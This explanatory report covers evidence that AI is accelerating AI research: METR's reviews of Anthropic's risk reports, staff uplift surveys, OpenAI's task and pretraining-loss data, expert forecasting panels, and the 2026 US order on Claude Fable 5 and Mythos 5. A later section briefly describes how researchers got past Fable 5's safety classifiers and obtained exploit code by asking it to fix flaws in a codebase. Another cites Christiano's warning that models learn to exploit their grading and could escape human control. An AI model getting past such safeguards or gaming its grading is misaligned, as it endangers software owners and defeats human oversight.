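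Cotra also calculated how much AI would have to multiply researchers' labour to double the pace of overall progress. Models improve through better algorithms and more training computation. If computation stays on its old trend, algorithms have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast, and Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty. If labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, AI has to multiply labour by the square of that speedup, or 4 to 9. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra estimates that the multiplier needed today is around 10.

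Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about 12, but the match with the calculated figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the calculation squares the algorithmic speedup and so magnifies any error. If overall progress is only 1.3 times as fast and algorithms normally supply half of it, algorithms improve 1.6 times as fast. That requires about 2.6 times as much labour (1.6 squared), before allowing for new ideas becoming harder to find.

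### A threshold at exactly two

In a public report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had significantly sped up its research, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two, and it thought this was more likely too high than too low, but it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration factor of 1.97.

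The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at twice the earlier pace. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), also from 5 November, METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic later told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration, and Cotra thinks it already has.

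No available measurement is precise enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2.03. When the plausible range runs from 1.3 to 3, whether a company has passed a threshold of exactly two depends largely on which estimate it chooses and how much uncertainty it accepts. An outside reviewer can at least make the company explain that choice.

### The staff survey that METR criticised

METR had been more critical of Anthropic's evidence in May, when it reviewed the company's February risk report. Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate AI research and therefore posed very little risk of this kind. The model had reached the top of most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes several faults in the survey.

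The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software and tools around it. The lowest answer available was "unlikely", which meant a chance below 50 per cent, so someone who thought the chance was 1 per cent had to give the same answer as someone who thought it was 45 per cent. All 16 employees could have put the chance at 40 per cent and still answered "unlikely", so even a unanimous result would have given little reassurance about a serious risk.

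Employees could also tell what the survey was for, because its title included the safety level that Anthropic was trying to rule in or out, and the key table covered abilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR thought this wording could lead people to understate what the model could do.

Five of the 16 initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It did not do the same with people whose answers implied low risk, so even if every conversation was fair, the procedure could only move the result towards lower risk. One of the five never directly answered the question, but Anthropic originally wrote that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR expected the company to correct that statement.

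METR also objected to the argument itself, saying that AI could greatly speed up research without automating all of it, for example by doing all the engineering and analysis while people chose the direction. METR later estimated that Anthropic's pace had increased greatly, which supports this objection because people there still do part of the research.

METR nevertheless agreed that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. It relied on its own tests and on the fact that, after months of public use, there were no credible reports that the model had substantially automated any dangerous field. Without such outside evidence, METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion. It recommended a larger survey with an answer option for chances below 1 per cent, and direct measures such as how fast algorithms were becoming more efficient.

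### How well people judge their own speed

METR's doubts about staff surveys go back to its 2025 randomised trial. Experienced open-source developers worked on their own projects, and METR randomly allowed or barred AI on each task. The developers took 19 per cent longer with AI, but afterwards believed it had cut their time by about 20 per cent. The tools of early 2025 are long out of date, so the trial no longer shows how much AI helps, but it remains good evidence that people can misjudge even whether AI speeds them up or slows them down.

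The developers thought their tasks had taken 0.8 times as long with AI as they would have without it, but the tasks had actually taken 1.19 times as long, so the developers overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If a reported uplift of 4x contained the same proportional error, the true uplift would be about 2.7x. Nobody knows whether Anthropic's staff overestimate their speed by that much, or at all.

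A later METR study with newer tools found that AI sped up software developers by a factor of 1.04 to 1.2, depending on the group (METR, 2026). The study had selection bias because by then some developers did not want to take part if they might have to work without AI, and others held back tasks for which they particularly wanted it.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. With AI, five take nine hours each and the other five take two. The true speedup is 100 hours divided by 55, or about 1.8x. If the developer leaves the two-hour tasks out of the study, the researchers measure 50 hours divided by 45, or about 1.1x. The 1.04x to 1.2x result is therefore more useful as a low estimate than as a typical one.

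Surveys give higher figures, partly because they ask about different things. In a May 2026 survey of AI use at work (METR, 2026), people reported working three times as fast at the median, but said that AI had increased the value of their work by a factor of only 1.4 to 2. The figures differ because AI often helps people do things that would not otherwise have been worth the time. An analyst who uses AI to produce five extra charts in an hour has saved many hours of drawing, but may have added little to the research.

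Respondents thought AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and they expected it to be 2.5 times as valuable by March 2027. METR had tentative reasons to doubt that the gains were this large, and its own staff gave lower estimates. The March 2025 figure covers the same period as the tools that slowed developers down in the trial, although the people and the work were different.

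Reports from Anthropic are higher still. According to wunan, a writer on the LessWrong forum, an earlier survey of heavy AI users at the company found a median uplift of 2x and a mean above 3x, which implies that a few people gave very large answers. The later survey gave 4x. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* takes this figure literally to mean that Anthropic would do just as well with no AI at all if its technical staff could fit four hours of work into every hour, including meetings, reading and thinking. It considers a gain of that kind very unlikely. Someone who writes code four times as fast could honestly answer "4x" without meeting that standard.

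Anthropic's code records don't depend on people's memory, but they measure only the amount of code contributed. In the second quarter of 2026, its engineers contributed eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, though the company does not reward people for writing more lines. Kwa, whose worked example started from this eightfold rise, concludes that researchers' output more than doubled, but he notes that others at METR disagree.

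Part of the disagreement is about quality, since Kwa's calculation assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025. METR's *Notes* summarise a separate study in which software project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed a standard set of automatic tests. The share of code that AI writes is an even poorer guide to speed, because AI could write nine tenths of a company's code while engineers spent as long as before deciding what they wanted and checking the result.

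### OpenAI's research tasks

OpenAI has published figures on whole tasks, which are closer to research than lines of code are. *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents, working without help, completed 46 per cent of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, compared with 23 per cent in March.

Success varied widely by kind of task. The agents managed 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code to run finished models for users. The overall success rate therefore depends on which tasks researchers assign. With equal numbers of these two kinds, agents would succeed 52 per cent of the time. If researchers learned to assign more monitoring tasks, so that these made up 70 per cent of the total, the rate would rise to 63 per cent without any improvement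 in the agents. The rate could also fall even as agents improve, because people give better agents harder work.

Doubling the success rate also does not double the speed of research. Suppose a researcher gives AI agents ten three-hour tasks, spends half an hour checking each result, and redoes the failures from scratch. At a success rate of 23 per cent, the researcher saves 6.9 hours but spends 5 hours checking, so the tasks take about 28 hours instead of 30, a speedup of about 1.07x. At 46 per cent, they take about 21 hours, a speedup of about 1.4x. Most of the benefit comes only once the agents succeed often enough to save more time than the checking takes, so a steady rise in success can produce a sudden rise in usefulness.

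The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the highest spenders reached $23,000. This shows how much researchers value the agents when the company pays, but it doesn't measure research results. OpenAI tracks those separately, including the number of experiments and its models' scores on a capabilities index. OpenAI still describes people as central to AI development.

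### OpenAI's pretraining loss

Task records show how much research AI does, but not whether that research leads to better models. On 22 November, OpenAI published a record of its pretraining loss, which helps show whether models are improving. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token in a large amount of text. The result is called a base model, and its loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. Loss is the logarithm of perplexity. At a perplexity of 4, the model is on average as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

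Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most of what modern AI can do comes from this ability to predict, and that companies should compare their progress on prediction. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed sample of the company's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity used to fall by about 2 per cent a year and now falls by about 14 per cent.

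The ratio is large partly because earlier progress was slow. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) observes that GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4, although it came almost three years later and was far more capable. OpenAI's gains in that period came mostly from later stages of training, which this measure leaves out.

A LessWrong user proposed a simple explanation for the bend in the line in *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026). In this account, OpenAI struggled for two years to make pretraining work at a larger scale. It then solved the problem, applied two years of ordinary human research at once, and had plenty of unused computing power to train larger models. The bend comes at almost exactly the same time as a model from about March 2026 that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described as two years of research coming to fruition together.

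A backlog can account for much of the change. Loss has fallen by an average of a little under 0.05 a year since 2022. The recent rate is about three times that average, a large increase but much less than sevenfold. If a backlog is the whole explanation, progress should slow once OpenAI has used it up. OpenAI's next internal model, which Cotra, Denain and Cunningham left out of their fit, improves on GPT-6.2 again, but one more model is not enough to tell the end of a backlog from a lasting trend.

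OpenAI also acknowledges that its sample of unseen text is small. Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve could be an artefact of the measurement, which Mowshowitz considers possible but unlikely. OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens when it moved from GPT-4 to GPT-4o. That change came in 2024, so it could distort the slow early period but would not by itself produce the steep fall since February 2026. The fit also uses release dates, so OpenAI could make the line steeper just by releasing models sooner after training.

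Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two indexes based on tests of finished models, the Epoch Capabilities Index and MCI, do not depart from their trends the way OpenAI's loss does. Three METR researchers suggested in a note of 5 December that models differ in how well they use additional output, such as longer reasoning. If so, the finished version of a much better base model could score about as expected because it gained less from longer reasoning. METR presents this as a hypothesis, and the note received less review than its main reports.

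The tests may also understate how much models have improved. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure. When the best models pass nearly every test, a much better model can score only slightly higher.

OpenAI's data therefore give only limited support to METR's estimate for Anthropic. The two accelerations occurred at different companies, began about four months apart and appear on different measures. The loss data also don't show the cause, because fixing a problem with large training runs could produce the same curve as AI researchers discovering better algorithms.

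### Discoveries that outsiders can count

If AI is speeding up research, public discoveries might become more frequent. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) plotted all the public records its researchers could find in August. Discoveries of software security flaws had accelerated sharply, while improvements to algorithms and code showed no dramatic acceleration. Mathematical results had accelerated somewhat, though they are harder to count. AI's record in mathematics has grown considerably since then.

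Optimisations are the closest of the three to AI research, but their lack of a public acceleration is weaker evidence against a large speedup at Anthropic or OpenAI than among outsiders using AI. People who find security flaws usually have to tell someone to get them fixed, whereas a company that finds a cheaper way to train models has good reason to keep it secret. METR's researchers thought it quite plausible that AI companies were making discoveries they did not disclose.

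### What redaction hides from forecasters

Anthropic said it made the redactions because the information could help other developers go faster, which suggests that METR saw something useful for research. Outsiders can't tell from this how strongly the evidence supports a doubling. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine them.

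METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of particular bottlenecks. This is the most serious gap for forecasts, because outsiders who disagree about whether a shortage of chips or ideas will slow research cannot use that analysis to settle the argument. METR's figure for how much AI speeds up progress is higher than the 1.15 to 1.3 times that Ryan Greenblatt had expected this year. Forecasters who use this figure have to rely on METR's judgement, because they cannot repeat the analysis.

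There are reasons to trust that judgement. METR depends on donations and takes no payment from the companies it evaluates, though they give it free use of their models (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). For its November assessment, METR could disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Anthropic had held a general right to veto publication of METR's May review, although it made no redactions. METR wants future agreements to let companies redact only sensitive information.

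OpenAI viewed the commercial risk differently when it published its loss record. Pachocki accepted that the data gave competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position but thought that shared safety measures were more urgent. Nathan Calvin, another observer, then said he strongly suspected that METR's unredacted report contained equivalent data for Anthropic. Anthropic released its own loss curve on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, called loss an excellent research tool but listed drawbacks to basing limits on AI development on it. He stressed that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining.

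Outsiders still cannot reproduce either curve, because they would need the companies' base models and test data. They also cannot directly compare the two companies' numbers, because a model's loss depends on the test text and on how the company divides it into tokens. An independent evaluator could test every company's base models on the same hidden text and adjust for the difference in tokens, but only if the companies gave it access.

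## What expert panels and professional forecasters expect

Outsiders can't inspect most of the company records behind the latest estimates, so many people rely on expert opinion. The Forecasting Research Institute, which collects predictions and later scores them, has run several surveys on AI progress, usually of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record of predicting world events. Both groups have generally expected much slower progress than the AI Futures Project does.

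### Six years of progress in two

METR's *Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration* (2025) is a pilot study that surveyed eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters with the Institute's help. All the experts had some experience forecasting AI trends, and five had either done machine-learning research or earned an advanced degree in a relevant field.

The main question was whether effective compute would grow by at least as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. The median expert gave this a 20 per cent chance and the median superforecaster 8 per cent.

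That threshold is demanding. If effective compute grew tenfold a year in the earlier period, to take a round number, it grew a millionfold in six years. It would now have to grow that much in two years, or about a thousandfold a year. The two years must also end before 2029, so they have to begin by about the start of 2027. Someone who expected research to speed up dramatically in late 2028 could still have given a low probability. The experts' 20 per cent estimate therefore applies only to a tripling within that deadline, not to whether automated research will ever triple the pace of progress.

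METR then asked what the forecasters would think if AI did better than human researchers on open-ended projects that take a month. The superforecasters' median rose from 8 to 18 per cent, while the experts' hardly moved, from 20 to 20.5 per cent. METR concluded that seeing AI compete with people on such projects would settle most of the disagreement between the groups. But the small change in the experts' median is odd if month-long projects are an important sign of an approaching acceleration. Either the experts already expected AI to manage such projects, or they thought this would reveal little about the pace of progress. With only eight experts, individual answers may also have changed a lot without much effect on the median.

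Neither group thought it would learn much from AI beating people at the day-long tasks in RE-Bench, because many already expected this to happen by 2027. The experts thought a threefold acceleration would be more likely than not if a panel of specialists agreed that AI could replace human researchers. Some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

The groups disagreed far more about the consequences. METR asked about four extreme events, such as world energy consumption doubling or halving within a year. The superforecasters' median probability was below 0.5 per cent for every event, and the experts' was above 18 per cent. Telling them to assume a threefold or even tenfold acceleration did not close the gap. The experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived and would greatly change energy use. The superforecasters were split on whether it meant AGI, and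 expected physical limits and human intervention to prevent the most extreme outcomes.

### What the 23 per cent measures

The Institute's larger project is a panel that answers new questions roughly every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes its 339 experts, who include highly cited AI scientists, economists, technical staff at AI companies and policy specialists. Unlike a one-off survey, questioning the same people repeatedly shows who changes their mind and who turns out to be right. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that the median date for AGI in surveys of AI researchers moved from 2061 to 2047, and that it is unclear whether the researchers were responding to evidence or following an old habit of placing AGI 15 to 25 years ahead.

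The panel's organisers described three versions of 2030. In the "rapid" version, AI can surpass the best human minds. Autonomous AI researchers finish years of research in days, weeks or months, no freelance software engineer can outperform AI, and an AI can write a novel good enough for a Pulitzer Prize. Robots can fix the plumbing in any home. This scenario requires AI to do all of these things reliably, and for no more than a human professional's salary. In the "slow" version, AI is a capable assistant that can handle about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours.

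"Rapid" progress differs from a software intelligence explosion because a company could automate its AI research by 2030 even if no one had built a robot that could do plumbing. Panellists had to choose the description that matched best overall.

The Institute first reported that the average expert gave the rapid version a 23 per cent chance and the slow one 28 per cent. But its question had asked what percentage of the panel would choose each description at the end of 2030. The blogger titotal, who had criticised the *AI 2027* models, points out in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* that the answer depends on how the forecaster expects other panellists to judge the evidence.

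Two experts can predict that the same share of a panel will choose "rapid" even if one thinks rapid progress is three times as likely as the other does. Suppose the first expert gives rapid progress a 10 per cent chance, and expects 90 per cent of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 15 per cent if it doesn't. Her best estimate of the share is 0.1 × 90 + 0.9 × 15, or about 23 per cent. The second gives rapid progress a 30 per cent chance and expects shares of 70 and 3 per cent, which also gives an estimate of about 23 per cent.

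The Institute corrected its report but defended the question, saying it could score the answers in 2030, whereas people may never agree on which version of the future came true. titotal agreed that questions that can be scored are valuable, but thought the Institute should also have asked for the probability directly. One superforecaster admitted that he had misread the question. Nobody knows how many panellists answered as though it asked for a probability, but if most did, the original figure of 23 per cent was about right.

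The forum user who first noticed the mistake also objected that the "slow" version was already ambitious, since it includes household robots that can load a dishwasher. Offering it as the lowest option could have pushed answers towards faster progress. In programming, however, the "slow" version has turned out to be modest. Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours on METR's tasks in early 2026, although those tasks are not a sample of freelance work.

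### The panel's forecasts in 2026

In April and May 2026 the panel forecast when AGI would arrive. The question defined AGI as an AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming they would, the median forecast was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

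The headline year of 2050 therefore leaves out respondents' doubts about whether AGI will arrive this century at all. The experts' answers imply roughly a 40 per cent chance by 2050, which is half of 80 per cent. That year is 24 years after the survey, the same gap as in the 2023 survey of AI academics, which gave 2047. The two surveys asked different questions, but both results fit a long-standing pattern of predicting AGI about two decades ahead.

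The experts also expected progress to slow suddenly. When the survey opened, the longest time horizon at an 80 per cent success rate was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected this to slightly more than double in eight months, reaching 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. But the median date for eight hours was 2030, so the next increase of similar proportion would take at least three years. Superforecasters expected eight hours in 2028. A slowdown is possible, for instance if companies run short of computing power, but a sudden change of that size needs a specific reason.

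*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports a survey of experts and superforecasters conducted in May and June. The median respondent in each group gave a 50 per cent chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Those who expected an early restriction cited Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model and new European powers that would take effect in August. Those who expected a later one thought that voluntary restraint by companies would make government action unnecessary, and that governments usually regulate how people use a technology after its release.

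The survey closed on 10 June. Two days later, the American government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models. Predicting this order would have earned a forecaster no credit, because Anthropic had already released both models.

### What AI researchers expect their companies to do

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports on interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025, each lasting 40 to 60 minutes. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and the rest worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits. The interviewers asked whether AI would automate AI research, what companies would do with systems that could do this, and which risks and remedies mattered most.

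Twenty of the 25 researchers considered automated AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Most expected AI to progress from helping with code to doing research by itself, but they disagreed about how hard the last part would be. Company researchers mostly saw a clear path through gradual improvements. Academics more often saw obstacles that would take new ideas to overcome, such as recognising which research ideas are important before anyone has tried them.

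People on both sides had explanations for the divide. One former company researcher said that insiders had seen earlier arguments against rapid progress proved wrong. An academic said that colleagues who raise the idea of an intelligence explosion risk being treated as cranks. Sceptics answered that companies have investors to impress, and several company researchers acknowledged that strong believers are more likely to take jobs there. Insiders have probably seen better evidence, but they also have stronger motives to believe in fast progress.

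Murphy and colleagues found no comparable divide in the larger panel, only small differences between computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists. The interviews included seven current company researchers and nine academics, so a few different volunteers could have changed the results considerably.

The interviewers also asked whether companies would release models that could meaningfully speed up AI research. Field and colleagues write in their summary that 17 of the 25 interviewees expected companies or governments to increasingly keep such models for themselves. But in the detailed results, only half of the 20 people who gave a clear answer expected companies to keep these models internal. A fifth expected public release, and the rest thought it would depend on the company or on what governments did. By "internal", people generally meant withheld from customers,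 but not necessarily from government agencies.

The most common reason for expecting secrecy, given in 12 interviews, was that releasing a model would also help competitors. In ten interviews, participants said that companies have limited computing power and may gain more from using it for research than from selling it. One researcher suggested that $100,000 of computing could replace $1 million in researchers' salaries. Ten people cited the need for revenue and investment as a reason to expect release. A startup founder thought researchers overrate the chance of secrecy, since companies have to raise another $20 billion every year. Several participants expected a compromise in which companies sell weaker versions and keep the best model.

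These counts are more useful for understanding the arguments than for estimating how common each view is. Field's team invited 182 people, and 86 per cent did not take part. Ten of the 25 participants came through personal contacts and recommendations. Others had published on self-improving AI, and people who find the idea silly are less likely to publish on it. Claude sorted the answers about release into categories. One author identified the recurring themes, and nobody checked whether a second reader would have found the same ones.

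### Changes of mind in autumn 2026

By late 2026 some forecasters were saying publicly that they had been too cautious. In March 2025 Benjamin Todd argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and many readers accused him of believing company hype. When he checked his numbers 18 months later, he found that AI had advanced faster than his projections for the end of 2026, and he concluded that he had instead underestimated progress (Todd 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*).

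In November the AI Futures Project moved its forecast dates earlier in response to METR's assessment of Anthropic. Two weeks after that assessment, Croxton (2026) reported in *'I was seriously wrong'*, on the defence news site Defense One, that experts thought superintelligent AI could arrive as soon as 2027, because AI was speeding up research and might create a runaway loop. The 2027 date is the early end of a forecast, not its median.

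At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that month, Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, said he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (2026). He worries that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that they are learning to exploit the grading. A takeover requires AI to become powerful enough, pursue the wrong goals and escape human control, so his statement is not a forecast of when superintelligence will probably arrive. "High" could also mean 10 per cent to one listener and 60 per cent to another. Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer, said at the same event that superintelligence was closer than expected and that nobody knew how to keep it under control.

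Journalists tend to report on people who have changed their minds, so their stories can't show how common this is. The panel gives a better idea, at least up to spring 2026. In summer 2025 and again in April and May 2026, 264 experts and superforecasters rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale where 8 stands for a technology like electricity. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Fifteen per cent of the panel raised their rating by more than one level, and 11 per cent lowered it by more than one level.

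### The panels' record so far

Most of the panel's questions concern years still to come, but some already have an answer.

| Question | Median expert's forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on a set of hard programming problems | 14 per cent in 2026, 33 per cent by the end of 2030 | 33 per cent soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
| Longest time horizon at 80 per cent success by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |

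The experts' programming forecast looks five years off, but the test was small. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* attributes the record score to OpenAI's GPT-5.2. A reader pointed out that this meant solving 5 of 15 problems. Earlier models had solved only one each, though not all the same one, for a combined total of three. The experts' forecast of 14 per cent amounted to about two problems, so they were off by about three.

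A good forecaster's median should be too low about half the time, so a single underestimate is weak evidence of bias. But the errors here all go in the same direction, and the Forecasting Research Institute had already found in 2025 that both experts and superforecasters underestimated AI's progress on three older tests. These misses are not independent, though, because one period of unexpectedly fast progress can make many forecasts too low at once.

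Superforecasters' general record doesn't show that people should trust them over experts on this subject. In 2022 the Institute asked 169 people about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and experts did about equally well on the 38 questions with answers by mid-2025. Todd looked at AI forecasts over the past 18 months and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, and experts somewhat less. AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they predicted within six months usually took six to 18 months. But anyone who always predicts fast progress will do well in a fast period, and company leaders also benefit when investors believe them.

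Accurately predicting test scores doesn't make someone right about AGI. Epoch AI found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict higher test scores, but a person can expect excellent scores and still think AGI is decades away. Ege Erdil, who helped estimate the returns to software research, has argued for such long timelines, and he differs from Lifland mainly in how well he thinks test scores measure real ability. The panel's misses are therefore good evidence that it underestimated short-term progress, but weaker evidence against its median of 2050.

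Nearly all these forecasters also depend on public evidence. The panel gave its AGI dates six months before METR published its assessment of Anthropic, and its members still can't read the redacted parts. New evidence can bring a panel's forecasts closer together, but that agreement is only as reliable as the evidence its members share. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasts of biological risk converged after participants saw the results of a laboratory trial and one another's predictions.

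AI may soon make such surveys much cheaper to repeat. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that specialised AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on ordinary questions, which would take a team of superforecasters weeks to answer, at a cost of thousands of dollars. It is less clear how well AI forecasters handle conditional questions, such as how much faster AI would progress if it could outperform researchers on month-long projects.

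## The 2026 United States order on Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5

In *AI 2027*, the developer makes the important decisions about who may use its models. In June 2026, however, the American government overruled a developer about a model already on sale, when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from accessing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not quickly tell which users were foreign nationals, so it switched both models off for everyone. The department withdrew the order 18 days later, after Anthropic tightened its safeguards and promised the government more cooperation on future models.

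### One model in two versions

Anthropic had been voluntarily limiting access since 7 April, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to release the model to the public. *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had found thousands of serious "zero-day" vulnerabilities, which are flaws unknown to a program's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of the video program FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times without finding the problem.

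Attackers and defenders can both use this skill, and Anthropic wanted defenders to have it first. It gave the model to eleven partners, including Apple, Cisco and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reported that roughly 200 organisations, including the American government, had access by June. OpenAI ran a similar scheme. *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (Axios, 2026) observed that AI companies were now helping to decide which defenders could use the most advanced tools.

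On 9 June Anthropic released an upgraded model in two versions. The public got Fable 5, and a few approved Glasswing partners got Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards. Fable 5's main safeguard is a set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that screen requests and answers for danger. If a user asks for help with an attack, the classifiers block Fable 5, and the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Constellation Research's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) noted that Fable 5 cost twice as much as Opus 4.8.

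Because classifiers make mistakes, Anthropic set them to block many requests that are probably harmless. For example, Fable 5 might refuse to help a programmer test the login page of her own website. With this safety margin, someone whose clever wording gets slightly past the classifiers should still get only harmless help, not a working attack. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company made the margin much larger than in any earlier release. The larger margin made sense because these safeguards were all that kept the public from using Mythos 5's hacking abilities.

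### The order of 12 June

Researchers at Amazon, one of the Glasswing partners, found a way past the safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic described the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws in it. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the administration complained that Anthropic had failed to respond seriously to concerns Amazon had raised.

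Three days after the release, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model. According to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026), Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a possible jailbreak, a technique for getting past a model's safeguards.

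The letter was an "is informed" notice. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the Commerce Department's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, can use such a notice to tell one company, in confidence, that it needs a licence for a particular kind of export. Lutnick's letter was compulsory, whereas the executive order President Trump had signed ten days earlier set up voluntary cooperation between AI companies and the government on releasing powerful models.

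Export law also explains why the order applied inside the United States. If an American company shows controlled source code to a Canadian engineer working in Seattle on a temporary visa, the law treats this as an export to Canada, known as a "deemed export". The order therefore covered foreigners living in America, including Anthropic employees. It barred them from using the company's best models for any purpose, including AI research.

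American citizens could legally have kept using both models, but the order took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off. Many requests also come through other companies' software, so a request from an American bank could still come from a foreigner. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) pointed out that a business could break the rules if its internal tools or automated agents passed a foreign employee's request to either model.

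| From | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | The public worldwide | A small group of approved partners |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | No customers | More than 100 American institutions |
| 1 July | The public worldwide | Approved American organisations, with talks continuing about other partners |

### Who kept access to a Mythos model

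Lutnick's letter named Mythos 5 and Fable 5 but not the older Mythos Preview. Two American companies, Cisco and the industrial security firm Dragos, confirmed that they could still use the preview, which can search products for flaws. The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lost its access. Constantin concludes that access depended on the export rule, not on merit.

Parts of the National Security Agency, the US electronic intelligence service, also lost Mythos 5 in June, but probably for a different reason. An order about foreign nationals would not by itself require American intelligence officers to stop using the model. *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, Nextgov, 2026) links the loss to a supply-chain dispute with Anthropic. The agency belongs to the Defense Department, which had already cancelled its contracts with the company. *US Authorizes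 Limited Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) traces the dispute to Anthropic's refusal to allow the use of its technology for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons.

### How the government lifted the controls

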